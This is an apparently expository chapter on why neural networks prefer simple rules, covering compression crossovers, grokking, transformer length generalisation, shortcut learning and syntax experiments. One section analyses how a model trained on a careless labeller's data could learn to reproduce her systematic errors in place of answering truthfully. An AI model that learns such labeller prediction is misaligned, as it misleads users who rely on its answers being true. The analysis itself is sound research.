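Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use this two-part message to predict which features a neural network will rely on. For N examples drawn independently from a fixed source, the expected length of the message is

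L + N · (h + d)

Here L is the length of the model's description. The number h is the randomness in each label that no model could predict, so it is the same for every candidate. The number d is how many extra bits per label a model needs because its predictions are not the best possible.

Take a simple model with costs Lₛ and dₛ, and a complex model with a larger L_c and a smaller d_c. The simple one gives the shorter message when N is small, and the complex one does when N is large. Setting the two totals equal gives the crossover:

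N* = (L_c − Lₛ) / (dₛ − d_c)

If the complex model takes 600 more bits to describe and saves 0.05 bits per example, then N* is 600 / 0.05 = 12,000 examples.

A complex rule that gets every label right saves 0.05 bits per label over a simple rule that gets about one in 180 wrong. Over 12,000 examples, the simple rule makes about 67 mistakes, and correcting each one takes roughly nine bits, or 600 bits in all. Sending the complex rule takes fewer bits than keeping the simple rule and listing its exceptions only when the simple rule makes more mistakes than that.

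In an ambiguous training set, the two rules waste the same number of bits per label. The formula's denominator is then zero, so there is no crossover, and the shorter rule keeps its advantage however many examples are added.

### Too little data and too much

Marty and colleagues point out that a learner of this kind can go wrong in two opposite ways. They consider data from several "environments", sources in which the same features go with different labels. For example, in one collection of water bird and land bird pictures, the water birds may nearly always be on water, while in another they often aren't. One model classifies the birds only by whether there is water in the background. A second uses the bird itself; it takes more bits to describe but works in every environment. A third identifies the collection from small signs in the picture, then uses the associations that hold there.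 It predicts best on the training data and takes the most bits to describe, but its associations may fail in a new collection.

Below some number of examples, N_min, the learner uses the background because recognising birds would take more extra bits to describe than it would save in encoding the labels. If the third model predicts better than the second, there is also an upper limit, N_max, beyond which the learner switches from the robust rule to the one that depends on the environment. Both limits come from the crossover formula. More varied training data lower N_min because the background then predicts the labels less well.

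To test this, the researchers used images of handwritten digits, and the task was to decide whether each digit was at least 5. They split the images into two environments. In the first, they coloured images with the label "below 5" green and the others red, and in the second they did the reverse.

In the experiment on shortcuts, a quarter of the images came from the second environment, so colour predicted the label 75% of the time, while the digit's shape always predicted it. By the formula above, the colour rule needs about 0.81 extra bits per label. The learner should therefore prefer the shape rule once 0.81 · N exceeds the extra bits needed to describe it.

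In the experiment on environment-dependent rules, half the images came from each environment, so colour alone did not predict the label. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, which limited the shape rule to 85% accuracy. They replaced the last column of pixels in each image with one of 50 random patterns reserved for its environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify an image's environment and then read the label from the colour.

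They measured the complexity of each model by how quickly a network learned it. They shuffled every feature except one, trained fresh networks on larger and larger samples, and recorded how well each network predicted the next batch of labels. The description length was the total extra loss, in bits, of these predictions compared with the final network's. On this measure, a feature is simple if the network can learn it from few examples. They also included half-trained networks as candidate models, such as one that recognises only the rough shape of a digit.

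Small networks with two hidden layers switched features at about the sample sizes the calculation predicted. Across all versions of the task, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. The networks stopped using colour sooner when it was a worse guide to the label, and kept using the digit's shape for longer when there were more patterns to memorise. In the second experiment, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate sample sizes and then fell as the networks learned the patterns. The researchers conclude that limiting training data can sometimes protect a robust rule.

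This measure deals with the problem of language by using the learner itself as the language. It also makes the high correlation somewhat less surprising, since both the prediction and the outcome depend on how fast the same kind of network learns a feature. The test was still real, because the researchers took their measurements with one useful feature at a time and then predicted what networks would do when several were available.

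### A labeller who makes systematic mistakes

The crossover formula seems to imply a problem for people who label data by hand, although Marty and colleagues don't draw this inference. Suppose someone labels statements as true or false and marks every statement with a citation as true without checking the citation, so that 1% of her labels are wrong. The intended procedure is to answer truthfully. The competing procedure, *labeller prediction*, is to give whatever label she would give, including her mistakes.

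Suppose labeller prediction takes 2,000 bits more to describe than truthful answering, because it contains everything needed to answer truthfully plus the labeller's habit with citations. Truthful answering misses 1% of the labels, which adds about 0.081 bits per label to its message. The two messages are equally long at about 25,000 examples (2,000 / 0.081), of which about 250 are mistakes. With more examples, labeller prediction gives the shorter message, so a learner that follows the principle will choose it and trust unchecked citations in statements she never saw.

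More careful labelling delays the switch but doesn't prevent it. If only one label in a thousand is wrong, the waste is about 0.011 bits per label and the crossover moves to roughly 175,000 examples. The labeller can prevent the switch only by making no systematic mistakes in the training data. Random slips, such as hitting the wrong key, don't contribute to it, because no rule can predict them, so they are part of h and count equally against every model.

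The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has used labeller errors in a similar argument about models that answer questions. The calculation assumes that answering truthfully is the shorter procedure. If predicting the labeller's answers were shorter, that procedure would lead at every sample size.

The second digit experiment comes close to testing this. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels at random and chose each image's colour after the flip, so the colour matched the wrong label. A network that knew the environment could therefore predict even the flipped labels. With enough data, the networks relied less on the digit's shape, which gives the correct answer, and more on the features that reproduce the errors. The researchers had deliberately put a clue to these artificial errors in the image, and a person's mistakes may be much harder to predict.

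### How real training differs from the calculation

The calculation describes an ideal learner that compares every candidate and picks the one with the shortest total message. Ordinary training instead adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on the examples. Apart from devices such as weight decay, it does not explicitly penalise complicated models, so any preference for short descriptions has to come from the architecture, the starting weights and the path the optimiser takes.

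Language models may do something similar when they learn from examples in their prompt, though the reason to think so is indirect. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual training objective, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), is equivalent to a form of compression called prequential coding, in which a learner encodes each item using what it has learned from the earlier ones. Minimising that objective means reducing both the training error and the complexity of the model that the network forms from its prompt. This result concerns what a network does with its prompt after training, and it doesn't establish that training itself finds the shortest set of weights.

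The calculation also assumes that each candidate uses separate features, so the ideal learner switches from one candidate to another all at once. The networks in the digit experiments switched gradually and used both near the crossover. A model trained on a person's labels could likewise reproduce some of her mistakes and not others. If each kind of mistake has its own crossover, the model would first learn those that are frequent and easy to describe. It might copy her habit with citations after 25,000 examples and her confusion about some rare disease only after several million.

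Finally, N counts independent examples from a source that doesn't change. Ten copies of the same statement don't provide ten times the evidence, and a large data set may contain fewer independent cases of a mistake than its size suggests. The number of bits each procedure takes is even harder to find. Marty and colleagues had to train a network from scratch for every point on their curves, so they kept to small networks and simple images. A large language model would have to be trained many times to do the same, so the 2,000 bits for the labeller's habit is a guess, and a different guess would move the crossover in proportion.

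## What neural networks treat as simple

In Python, the test for "odd" is shorter than the test for "odd, or at least 8", but a neural network has a fixed layout and a list of weights rather than lines of code. Many lists of weights compute the same function, and some functions have far more lists than others. This suggests a counterpart to program length. We can draw the weights at random, instead of tossing coins to write a program, and see which function the network computes. A function that comes up often is "short" for that network. The *parameter-to-function map* is the rule that links each setting of the weights (the parameters) to the function it computes.

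### Drawing weights at random

The smallest interesting case is a single unit with two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1. It answers "yes" if

w₁a + w₂b + c > 0

and "no" otherwise. There are four possible inputs and therefore 16 possible functions. If w₁, w₂ and c come independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a little geometry gives the exact share of draws that produce each function.

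| Function | Share of random draws |
|---|---|
| always "yes" | 27.7% |
| always "no" | 27.7% |
| a | 4.8% |
| a or b | 4.2% |
| a and not b | 3.5% |
| a and b | 1.5% |
| a or b, but not both | 0% |

The other nine functions are variants of these, with the inputs swapped or the answers reversed.

The constant functions are the most likely, as they would be in Python, but the order below them is less familiar. "a or b" is nearly three times as likely as "a and b", although a programmer would consider them equally simple. "a or b, but not both" is just `a^b` in Python, but no choice of weights lets a single unit compute it.

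Now suppose the training set contains only two examples, "no" when both inputs are 0 and "yes" when both are 1. "a or b" and "a and b" both fit, with odds of about 2.9 to 1 in favour of "a or b". If we write the inputs as −1 and 1 instead, the odds become even. The rules and labels are the same, so the change comes only from how we encode the inputs.

### From ordered to chaotic networks

Larger networks have to be studied by computer rather than by geometry. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, published in its final form in 2025, reports experiments by Mingard and colleagues on strings of seven binary digits. They drew random weights 100 million times for a network with ten hidden layers of 40 units and recorded which function each draw produced. Each function is a list of 128 binary answers, one per string, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

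To measure complexity, they wrote the 128 answers in a fixed order as one string and applied a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is related to the methods used to compress zip files. It counts the new patterns that appear as one reads along the string, so a repetitive string has a low count. This count is a rough stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity.

For networks with common settings, the probability P(f) of drawing a function f falls off exponentially as its complexity K(f) grows:

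P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b are constants that don't depend on f. This looks much like Solomonoff's prior, but it is only an upper limit. A complex function can't be likely, whereas a simple one may be likely or not. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) makes the same point about a related result: some simple functions are unlikely to come from a random network. So from the fact that P is less complex than Q, it doesn't follow that P has the higher prior.

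To test whether this prior matters, the researchers changed it by varying the spread of the random weights, and kept the rest of the network the same. The network's units used tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends. With a small spread, the network is in an "ordered" regime, where two slightly different inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers. With a large spread it becomes "chaotic", and small differences grow from layer to layer. Changing one digit of the string can then easily flip the answer, so the list of 128 answers looks irregular.

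Even a chaotic network is strongly biased towards simple functions. At the largest spread, 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. Nearly every random draw is still complex, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, faster than the probability of each one falls. At a spread of 1, the two rates are about equal, so a random draw is about as likely to have low complexity as high.

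The effect persists after training. For each of several target functions, the researchers trained 1,000 networks on 64 of the 128 strings. At a spread of 1, the function the networks learned most often was usually simpler than the target, and at a spread of 8 it was usually more complex.

They then tried to predict these outcomes without training anything. For a training set S of m examples, they estimated the probability of ending up with a function of complexity K as

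P(K | S) ∝ P(K) · (1 − ε(K))^m

P(K) is the share of random draws with complexity K, so it depends only on the network. The other factor depends only on the data, through ε(K), the share of all inputs that a function of complexity K gets wrong. The researchers estimated this factor from the five best functions at each K. If those functions are wrong on 10% of inputs, each has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting all 64 examples. The predictions followed the main trends in the trained networks across three targets, different training set sizes and both spreads.

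That is good evidence that the prior explains much of what training does, but the prediction is about groups of functions with the same complexity and doesn't rank two particular functions. The test strings were also a random half of the same 128 strings, so the experiment didn't test off-distribution behaviour. For images, the researchers could only check whether the same pattern appears. Networks trained to perfect accuracy on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 small colour photographs made more mistakes on new images when their initial weights had a larger spread.

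### Lookup tables and general rules

Random draws ignore weight decay. It makes large weights costly and so provides another measure of simplicity.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, used this idea to explain *grokking*. Power and colleagues gave it that name in 2021, when they found that a network can fit its training data perfectly, do badly on new inputs for a long time, and then suddenly get those right as well. The standard task is addition modulo a number such as 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. For 113, the network trains on some of the 12,769 possible sums.

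Varma and colleagues suppose that the network contains two competing mechanisms, or "circuits". One memorises the training sums like a lookup table, and the other does the addition. Both give the right answer on every training sum, but training doesn't stop there. It minimises

fitting error + α · ½‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and α sets the strength of weight decay. The fitting error keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, which usually requires larger weights, while the second term pushes the weights down. A circuit that reaches a given confidence with smaller weights is more "efficient", and training gradually strengthens it at the expense of the other. If the lookup table forms quickly and the adding circuit forms slowly but is more efficient, the result is grokking.

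The lookup table needs more weight for every sum it stores, whereas the adding circuit gets new sums right without changing. Suppose, as an invented example, that the table needs 0.5 units of squared weight per sum and the adding circuit uses 900 in total. The two are then equally efficient at 1,800 sums. The table is more efficient below this *critical dataset size*, and the adding circuit is more efficient above it.

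The researchers trained some networks on random labels, which could only be memorised, and found that the weights needed to reach a given confidence grew with the number of examples. In networks that had learned to add, the weights needed stayed the same size as examples were added.

They also predicted an effect that nobody had reported: a network that has already learned to add should go back to memorising if it continues training on a small part of the data, below the critical size. It did, even though it already answered all of those examples correctly, and they called this "ungrokking". Accuracy on the remaining sums fell sharply from near perfect to near zero at a certain data size, which was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory requires. They also looked for networks whose accuracy would stay in between when trained on close to the critical amount of data.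 At least 6 of 200 clearly did, and one ended with 83% of the test sums right.

Here, more data from the same source changes which rule a network learns, even though both rules fit the labels. A lookup table becomes more complex with each example, but the snow rule for labradors doesn't, because it already fits every new photograph from the same source. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect networks to learn general rules rather than memorised lists, but not to expect them to learn the breed rather than the snow.

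In later tests, grokking was usually linked to weight size. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked 20 training runs, 14 of which showed a real delay between memorising and generalising. In all 14, the weights were smaller when the network generalised than when it had finished memorising. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), networks with the same layout and weight decay began to generalise at nearly the same overall weight size. A tenfold change in the learning rate (the size of each training step) changed the time before generalisation by a factor of seven but barely changed that weight size.

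It is less clear whether smaller weights are the cause. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular arithmetic without any weight decay, while the weights kept growing. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes an experiment that periodically scaled the weights back to their original size. The networks still generalised quickly, and the paper's explanation is that large steps relative to the weights matter more than small weights themselves. Varma and colleagues knew of grokking without weight decay and called their account incomplete. They suspected that gradient descent has some other effect that also favours the general circuit, which would fit the observation that grokking is slower with less weight decay.

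In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), ordinary training led to grokking on modular addition, but some other methods of adjusting the weights, including one that uses only the sign of each gradient, did not. Networks trained with those methods fitted the training sums but got almost none of the new ones right for 15,000 passes through the data. The researchers measured how much weight remained in directions that make no difference to the training outputs. That amount separated the networks that generalised from those that didn't, in nine set-ups with three runs each. Weight decay removes weight from these directions, as it did with w₈, which the numbers 0 to 7 never used, but a method that doesn't follow the gradient can keep putting weight back.

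### Short for a person, long for a network

A person can state some rules in a few words even though almost no settings of a network's weights compute them. Parity is an example. The answer is "yes" if a row of binary digits contains an odd number of ones. A child can apply this rule, but changing any one digit flips the answer. For two digits, parity is "a or b, but not both".

The rule P from the sixteen-number example also means "odd", and logistic regression learned it easily because the inputs were binary numbers, whose last digit alone gives the answer. If the number seven is instead encoded as seven ones scattered among zeros, the same rule becomes parity, although a person would still describe it as "odd".

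Copying is even simpler to describe. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to repeat sequences of 2 to 10 symbols. A standard transformer failed completely on longer sequences. Success on inputs longer than any in training is called *length generalisation*. It is a clear case of extrapolation because "repeat everything" and "repeat everything, up to ten symbols" both fit the training data.

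Repeated symbols make copying harder for a transformer. A transformer is good at looking back for a matching symbol, so to copy "7 3 9 5", it can find the symbol it has just written, say 3, in the original and write whatever comes next. This works at any length if no symbol occurs twice. In "7 3 7 5", however, a 7 could be followed by 3 or by 5. The network then has to keep track of its position, and its training data included no position 15.

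*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) conjectures that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task. RASP-L is a small programming language whose basic operations resemble what a transformer can easily do. It has no loops or branches, and its programs must work for inputs of any length, as *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) explains. Counting, sorting, and copying strings with no repeated symbols all have short programs, and transformers do generalise on them. Nobody knew of a short program for parity, ordinary addition or copying with repeats, and transformers had trouble with all three.

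Addition shows the effect of format. The sum 4,995 + 5,004 is 9,999, while 4,995 + 5,005 is 10,000. Changing the last digit of one number changes the first digit of the answer, so a network that writes the answer from left to right has to work out all the carries before it writes anything. If it writes the last digit first, as people do on paper, each step needs only two digits and a carry. The network still has to find those two digits in long numbers, which again means keeping track of positions. Letters can mark the positions, so that 27 + 35 = 62 becomes "a2b7 + a3b5 = a6b2", and the network can find the digits by matching letters. With format changes like these, the researchers obtained what they describe as the first strong length generalisation on addition and parity in transformers trained from scratch.

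The letters make the sum longer and harder for a person to read. The numbers and the answer stay the same, so "add the two numbers" describes the task in both formats, but the procedure is short for a transformer in one format and long in the other. The same reasoning suggests that if a RASP-L program shorter than the correct one fits all the training lengths but fails beyond them, the network will learn the shorter program.

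One weakness of the conjecture is that failing to find a program for a task doesn't prove that none exists. Later researchers therefore replaced RASP-L with a more precise language, C-RASP, which counts symbols and compares the counts. It can express "more ones than zeros" but cannot test whether a count is odd. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that, given an idealised way of learning, transformers generalise to longer inputs on every task with a C-RASP program. Its experiments included languages that a very simple machine can recognise and a transformer can in principle handle. Trained transformers generalised on some of these and not on others, depending roughly on whether the language had a C-RASP program. A transformer can therefore fail to generalise to longer inputs even when some setting of its weights computes the right function.

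*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls this the most predictive framework for length generalisation its authors know. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), however, it guarantees only that an endless series of transformers, trained on longer and longer inputs, will eventually settle on one algorithm. This doesn't tell an engineer with one transformer how long the training examples must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no method can compute this length for all tasks in C-RASP. It can be computed for a restricted class, but may grow exponentially. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) extends such results to realistic transformers with limited numerical precision, and leaves training by gradient descent as a major problem for future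 work.

*From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) estimates the chance that a transformer with randomly drawn weights behaves like a given C-RASP program, and from that how many examples a learner would need. A program should take fewer examples to learn if more settings of the weights reproduce its behaviour, but nobody has tested this in experiments yet.

### Which network?

*A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) was early to object that neural networks have no single simplicity bias, because the bias depends on how the network is built. With a different activation function (the curve that each unit applies to its input) and a large enough spread of weights, 10,000 random draws on the seven-digit strings gave 10,000 different functions, with no sign of a preference for a few simple ones.

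In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined this across many types of network. They gave each network random weights, plotted the resulting function as an image, and measured how smooth and compressible the image was. Networks with ReLU, a popular activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, produced simple functions at any depth and weight size. With tanh or sine activations, the functions became much more complex as the weights grew or the network got deeper. Layer normalisation and residual connections, two other common components, tended to make the functions simpler, while multiplying internal signals with one another, as transformers do, tended to make them more complex. The number of units per layer made no difference.

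They also trained networks on images that each showed a handwritten digit next to a coloured band. The training label matched both the digit and the strength of the colour, so a network could learn either rule. They kept the labels the same and shifted the networks' preferred complexity by multiplying the input to each activation function by a constant. With a small constant, the trained networks relied on the colour, which is the simpler feature. With a medium one, they relied more on the digit, and with a large one, their accuracy on the digit fell again.

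Engineers rarely use sine curves, and the components in common use mostly favour simple functions. Teney and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that these components became popular because they suit real data. A follow-up paper, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), supports this suggestion for images. A program searching for the best activation function for image classification found curves almost identical to the standard ones. On some other tasks it found different curves, which favour more complex functions and work better.

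Neural networks can all favour simple functions in some sense but differ in which functions they treat as simple. In their 2026 study of algorithmic tasks, Teney and colleagues tuned a transformer's activation functions separately for each task. The tuned networks often learned two or three times faster, and on copying they handled a wider range of lengths. But a network tuned for one task was often worse than a standard one on another, except mainly when the tasks were closely related, such as ordinary and reversed addition. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in more than 6,000 small language models. Activation functions tuned on English text also worked well for computer code, but those tuned on mathematics questions did badly on English.

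Such differences may not show in ordinary tests. *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias* (2026) compares versions of a small language model trained with the same data order, initial weights and settings. The versions differed only in a function used in some of their attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier words the model uses. They performed about equally well on text like the training text but differed sharply on other kinds of text.

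### Singular learning theory

A more fundamental objection, from *singular learning theory*, is that description length may be the wrong measure of simplicity for neural networks. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function.

The theory measures complexity by a number λ, the *learning coefficient*. Roughly, it describes how quickly the share of suitable weights shrinks as one demands a better fit. If V(ε) is the share of settings with an error below ε, then for small ε

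V(ε) ≈ ε^λ

up to constants and logarithms. Take a model with one weight w between −1 and 1. If its error is w², then V is ε^(1/2), so λ is ½. If its error is w⁴, the bottom of the valley is flatter and λ is ¼. With ε at one in ten thousand, 1% of the settings are good enough in the first model and 10% in the second. As the number of examples n grows, a Bayesian learner compares two solutions that fit equally well by λ · log n, and the one with the smaller λ wins.

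In the simplest statistical models, every weight that matters contributes ½ to λ, so λ is half the number of such weights and the old link with description length holds. In a neural network, a weight can matter and still contribute less than ½ if the output barely changes when the weight is slightly off.

Suppose a machine runs a program but has a small chance of misreading each symbol. If one misreading of a bit spoils the output, that bit can add a penalty of ½. If the machine can misread the bit s times during a run and still give the right answer, the penalty is at most 1/(s + 2). Assuming that the penalties simply add up, a 100-bit program with no protection could have a total penalty of 50, while a 140-bit program that tolerates one misreading of each bit would have a total of at most about 47. On this view, "simple" partly means "robust to errors", so a rule with built-in redundancy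 may count as simpler than a shorter one.

It is unclear how far this applies to real networks, because the calculation is for a Bayesian learner that chooses among programs with reading errors, and nobody has established that training a neural network favours error correction in the same way. The theory is compatible with counting random weights, since V(ε) is itself a count of weights with a little error allowed. But it undermines the step from that count to the number of bits in a program. Mingard and colleagues support that step with experiments on small networks, but it may fail elsewhere.

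### Random draws and real training

People train networks by gradient descent rather than by drawing random weights until a set fits the training data. Mingard and colleagues claim that the two methods agree only "to first order", and note that the choice of training settings can cause smaller deviations.

The sixteen-number example shows how such a deviation arises. Suppose w₈ starts from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, and the even and odd training numbers again end up with scores of −3 and +3. Among random draws that fit the training data, about 45% follow P, 27% follow Q and 27% follow "odd and below 8". Training without weight decay doesn't change w₈, so it gives the same proportions. Training with weight decay for long enough moves w₈ close to zero in every run, so every model follows P. In this example, the prior from random draws predicts the results of training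 well only when there is no weight decay.

Networks whose weights Chiang and colleagues found without gradients generalised about as well as networks trained by gradient descent, which is evidence that gradient descent is not the source of the simplicity bias. Teney and colleagues could repeat that result with a standard network but not with one designed to have no preference for smooth functions, so a large part of the bias comes from the network's architecture. They add that gradient descent can still reach complex functions that random draws of the weights would almost never produce, and that nobody yet understands well how the two sources of bias interact.

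Predicting a trained network from random draws also requires choosing the right distribution for the weights, which remains an open problem. *Points of non-linearity of functions generated by random neural networks* (2023) studied very small networks whose output is a line with a few bends, and found that the positions of the bends depend heavily on this distribution.

### Predicting the winner for a given pair

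For some pairs of procedures, we can predict from these results which one a network will end up using. If one is a memorised list and the other is a general rule that the network can compute efficiently, ordinary training with weight decay and plenty of data will probably produce the rule. If both are rules for sequences of any length, and only one has a C-RASP program, a transformer is more likely to apply that one to inputs longer than those in training. If one rule depends on a single input digit and the other is the parity of many, a standard network will almost certainly learn the first.

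Pairs such as P and Q are harder to rank, because both are short, general and easy for the network to represent. An upper limit on each function's probability doesn't show which has the higher prior, and neither does a forecast for all functions of similar complexity. One could estimate their priors by drawing random weights, but 100 million draws can't measure a probability much below one in 100 million. A rule with a prior of 2⁻⁴⁰ comes up about once in a trillion draws. It is easier to train the network many times on the ambiguous data and test it on 8, 10, 12 and 14. This works well for small networks, but it measures the result rather than predicting it, and a new activation function or a different spread of initial weights may change that result.

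For a large language model, it is harder still to tell whether the prior favours answering truthfully or predicting the labeller. Nobody can write either procedure in C-RASP or draw random weights until one of them appears. The 2,000-bit difference in the earlier calculation would have to be measured in the model's own language, which is known only in part and only for much smaller networks.

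## Experiments in which two rules fit the same labels

In the coloured-digit experiments of Marty and colleagues, at least some labels contradicted the colour rule. In most of the experiments below, the labels fit both rules equally well, so only a separate test shows which rule the networks learned.

### A digit above a photograph

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined pictures from two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Every picture in one class had a 0 above a car, and every picture in the other had a 1 above a truck. A network could sort the 50,000 training pictures by the digit, the vehicle or both.

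To find out which half the networks used, the researchers replaced one half of each test picture with the same half of a randomly chosen picture. About half the new pictures combined a 0 with a truck or a 1 with a car. If a network uses only the digit, its accuracy stays the same when the vehicles change but drops to 50%, the level of guessing, when the digits change.

All four networks tested (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) behaved this way. Changing the vehicle barely affected even the scores behind their answers, so they were about as confident about a 0 above a truck as about a 0 above a car. GoogLeNet reached 95.4% when given only the vehicle half of the images, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn. Someone who used the full images to train a network to tell cars from trucks would have ended up with one that read the digits instead, and testing it on more images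 of the same kind would not have revealed this.

Most people's sense that the digits are simpler than the vehicles is only an impression, so Shah and colleagues also made artificial data in which they could measure a rule's simplicity by counting its cut-offs. Each input is a list of 50 numbers, any one of which is enough to determine the label. For the first number, a single cut-off separates the two classes. For each of the others, the classes alternate in five bands, so a rule needs four cut-offs. Networks of three different types used only the first number. One type still did so when the list contained 249 banded numbers and one simple number. When the researchers removed the simple number, the networks learned the bands and got everything right.

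In another version, the simple rule was also less accurate. For 10% of the inputs, the first number was almost unrelated to the label, so a rule with a single cut-off could be right at most 95% of the time. Each of the other numbers had seven bands and determined the label perfectly. Six networks of different sizes scored 94% to 95% on new data, and their accuracy fell to chance when the first number was randomised. They scored 98% to 99.9% on the training data, so they had apparently kept the simple rule and memorised many of its exceptions. An extensive search over training settings did not help, although the same networks could learn the seven-band numbers from the same amount of data when the first number was absent.

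The coloured-digit networks, in contrast, stopped using a less accurate colour rule once they had enough data. Either the training set here was too small to reach the crossover, or ordinary training doesn't always match the description-length calculation.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a small network with one hidden layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, extended the theory to data that no straight boundary can separate. They studied networks that start with very small weights. Early in training, the units that matter line up in a few directions, and adding units doesn't add directions. For one family of data sets, they showed that the simplicity bias becomes stronger late in training. This suggests that a half-trained network may be easier to adapt to new kinds of input than a fully trained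 one, and their experiments on joined digits and photographs supported this.

### Which verb moves to the front

English speakers turn "The children do dance" into a question by moving the auxiliary verb "do" to the front. "The children who don't sing do dance" has two auxiliaries, and speakers move the one that belongs to the main verb: "Do the children who don't sing dance?" The rule "move the first auxiliary" would give "Don't the children who sing do dance?", which is ungrammatical.

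The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that distinguish these rules, yet all of them learn to move the main auxiliary. He concluded that people are born with a bias towards rules that depend on a sentence's structure rather than its word order. Linguists still dispute both his claim about what children hear and his conclusion.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, put neural networks in the position that Chomsky ascribed to children. They trained networks from scratch on sentences with a vocabulary of 75 words. A marker at the end of each sentence indicated whether the network should copy it or turn it into a question. In every training sentence to be turned into a question, the first auxiliary was also the main one, as in "The children do see the dog that doesn't bark". Sentences in which the first auxiliary was not the main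 one, like the one about the children who don't sing, appeared only as sentences to copy. To tell which rule a network had learned, the researchers had it turn these sentences into questions and looked at the first word of its answer.

They combined three types of recurrent unit, which updates the network's memory after each word, with three forms of attention, which lets the network look back at earlier words. They trained each of the nine designs 100 times with different seeds. The table gives the median share of test questions that began with the main auxiliary.

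| Recurrent unit | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | (failed the ordinary test) | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

Almost all the other answers began with the first auxiliary, except for the SRN with attention by position, which used it 45% of the time. Six of the eight designs that passed the ordinary test therefore favoured the first auxiliary, one of them only barely. Changing from attention by position to attention by content made the SRN use the main auxiliary more often and the GRU use it less often. Neither kind of attention has any obvious connection with English grammar.

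McCoy and colleagues could explain part of the difference between the GRU and the LSTM. A GRU keeps its internal values between −1 and 1, whereas an LSTM's memory values can grow without limit. Unlimited values make it easier to count words, which may help the network find the first auxiliary. Adding the limit to the LSTM with attention by position raised its score from 5% to 43%, and removing it from the corresponding GRU lowered that model's score from 78% to 54%.

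The second task was to change verbs from the past to the present tense. In "my zebra by the yaks swam", the new verb can agree with its subject ("swims") or with the nearest noun ("swim"). Only networks built around the correct grammatical tree of each sentence followed sentence structure on both tasks. A network designed to work out such trees for itself chose the main auxiliary 5% of the time on the first task.

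### When transformers follow sentence structure

*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reports that transformers, too, strongly preferred rules that depend on word order. Two years later, Murty and colleagues found that transformers could learn the structural rule after a long delay, as in grokking. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues traced the disagreement to the training objective. The earlier transformers were trained to predict only the finished question, while Murty and colleagues used language models, which predict every word of the text, including the original sentence.

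Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives on five tasks, with five seeds for each combination. The transformers started from random weights, so they couldn't have picked up grammar from earlier training. Language modelling was the only objective that consistently favoured the structural rule. On English questions, these models chose the main auxiliary about 75% of the time on average, and some seeds did so every time. The closest alternative used the same type of network and the same text, but counted errors only on the question. At its best, with twelve layers, it averaged 60%, although three of the five seeds scored 100%. On German questions and on changing active sentences to passive ones, it could match language modelling.

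A language model has more labels to fit, since the words of the original sentence are now labels as well as inputs. None of these extra labels shows which auxiliary to move in a question, but Ahuja and colleagues suggest that they matter because they change which overall description is simplest. "Move the first auxiliary" looks like the shorter rule if the task is only to choose one word. A model that predicts whole sentences also has to capture how all the other words depend on one another. A grammar with phrases inside phrases may do this more compactly than a separate word-order rule for each dependency.

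To test the idea, they wrote structural and word-order grammars for a simpler task, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. They scored each grammar by its simplicity and by how well it predicted the data, much as the two-part message in the minimum description length principle does. Transformers tended to follow sentence structure when the structural grammar scored better. As the idea predicts, the transformers did not learn the structural rule in one case where the word-order grammar scored better. This evidence is a correlation over a few artificial data sets.

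A single network can also contain both rules. Ahuja and colleagues took a half-trained language model that chose the main auxiliary on 30% of test questions and switched off different sets of its attention heads, without changing any weights. With one set off, the model always chose the main auxiliary; with another off, it always chose the first auxiliary but still did perfectly on sentences like those in training. The same procedure failed on networks with random weights, so switching off heads was probably not enough to create the rules. The procedure still found both rules late in training, when the whole model mostly followed the structural rule.

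A learner can therefore acquire both rules, in a proportion that changes during training. Longer training helped the structural rule here, whereas in Tsoy and Konstantinov's theory training strengthens the bias towards simple features. It would therefore be unwise to rely on either long or short training to produce the intended procedure in general.

### How much the seed matters

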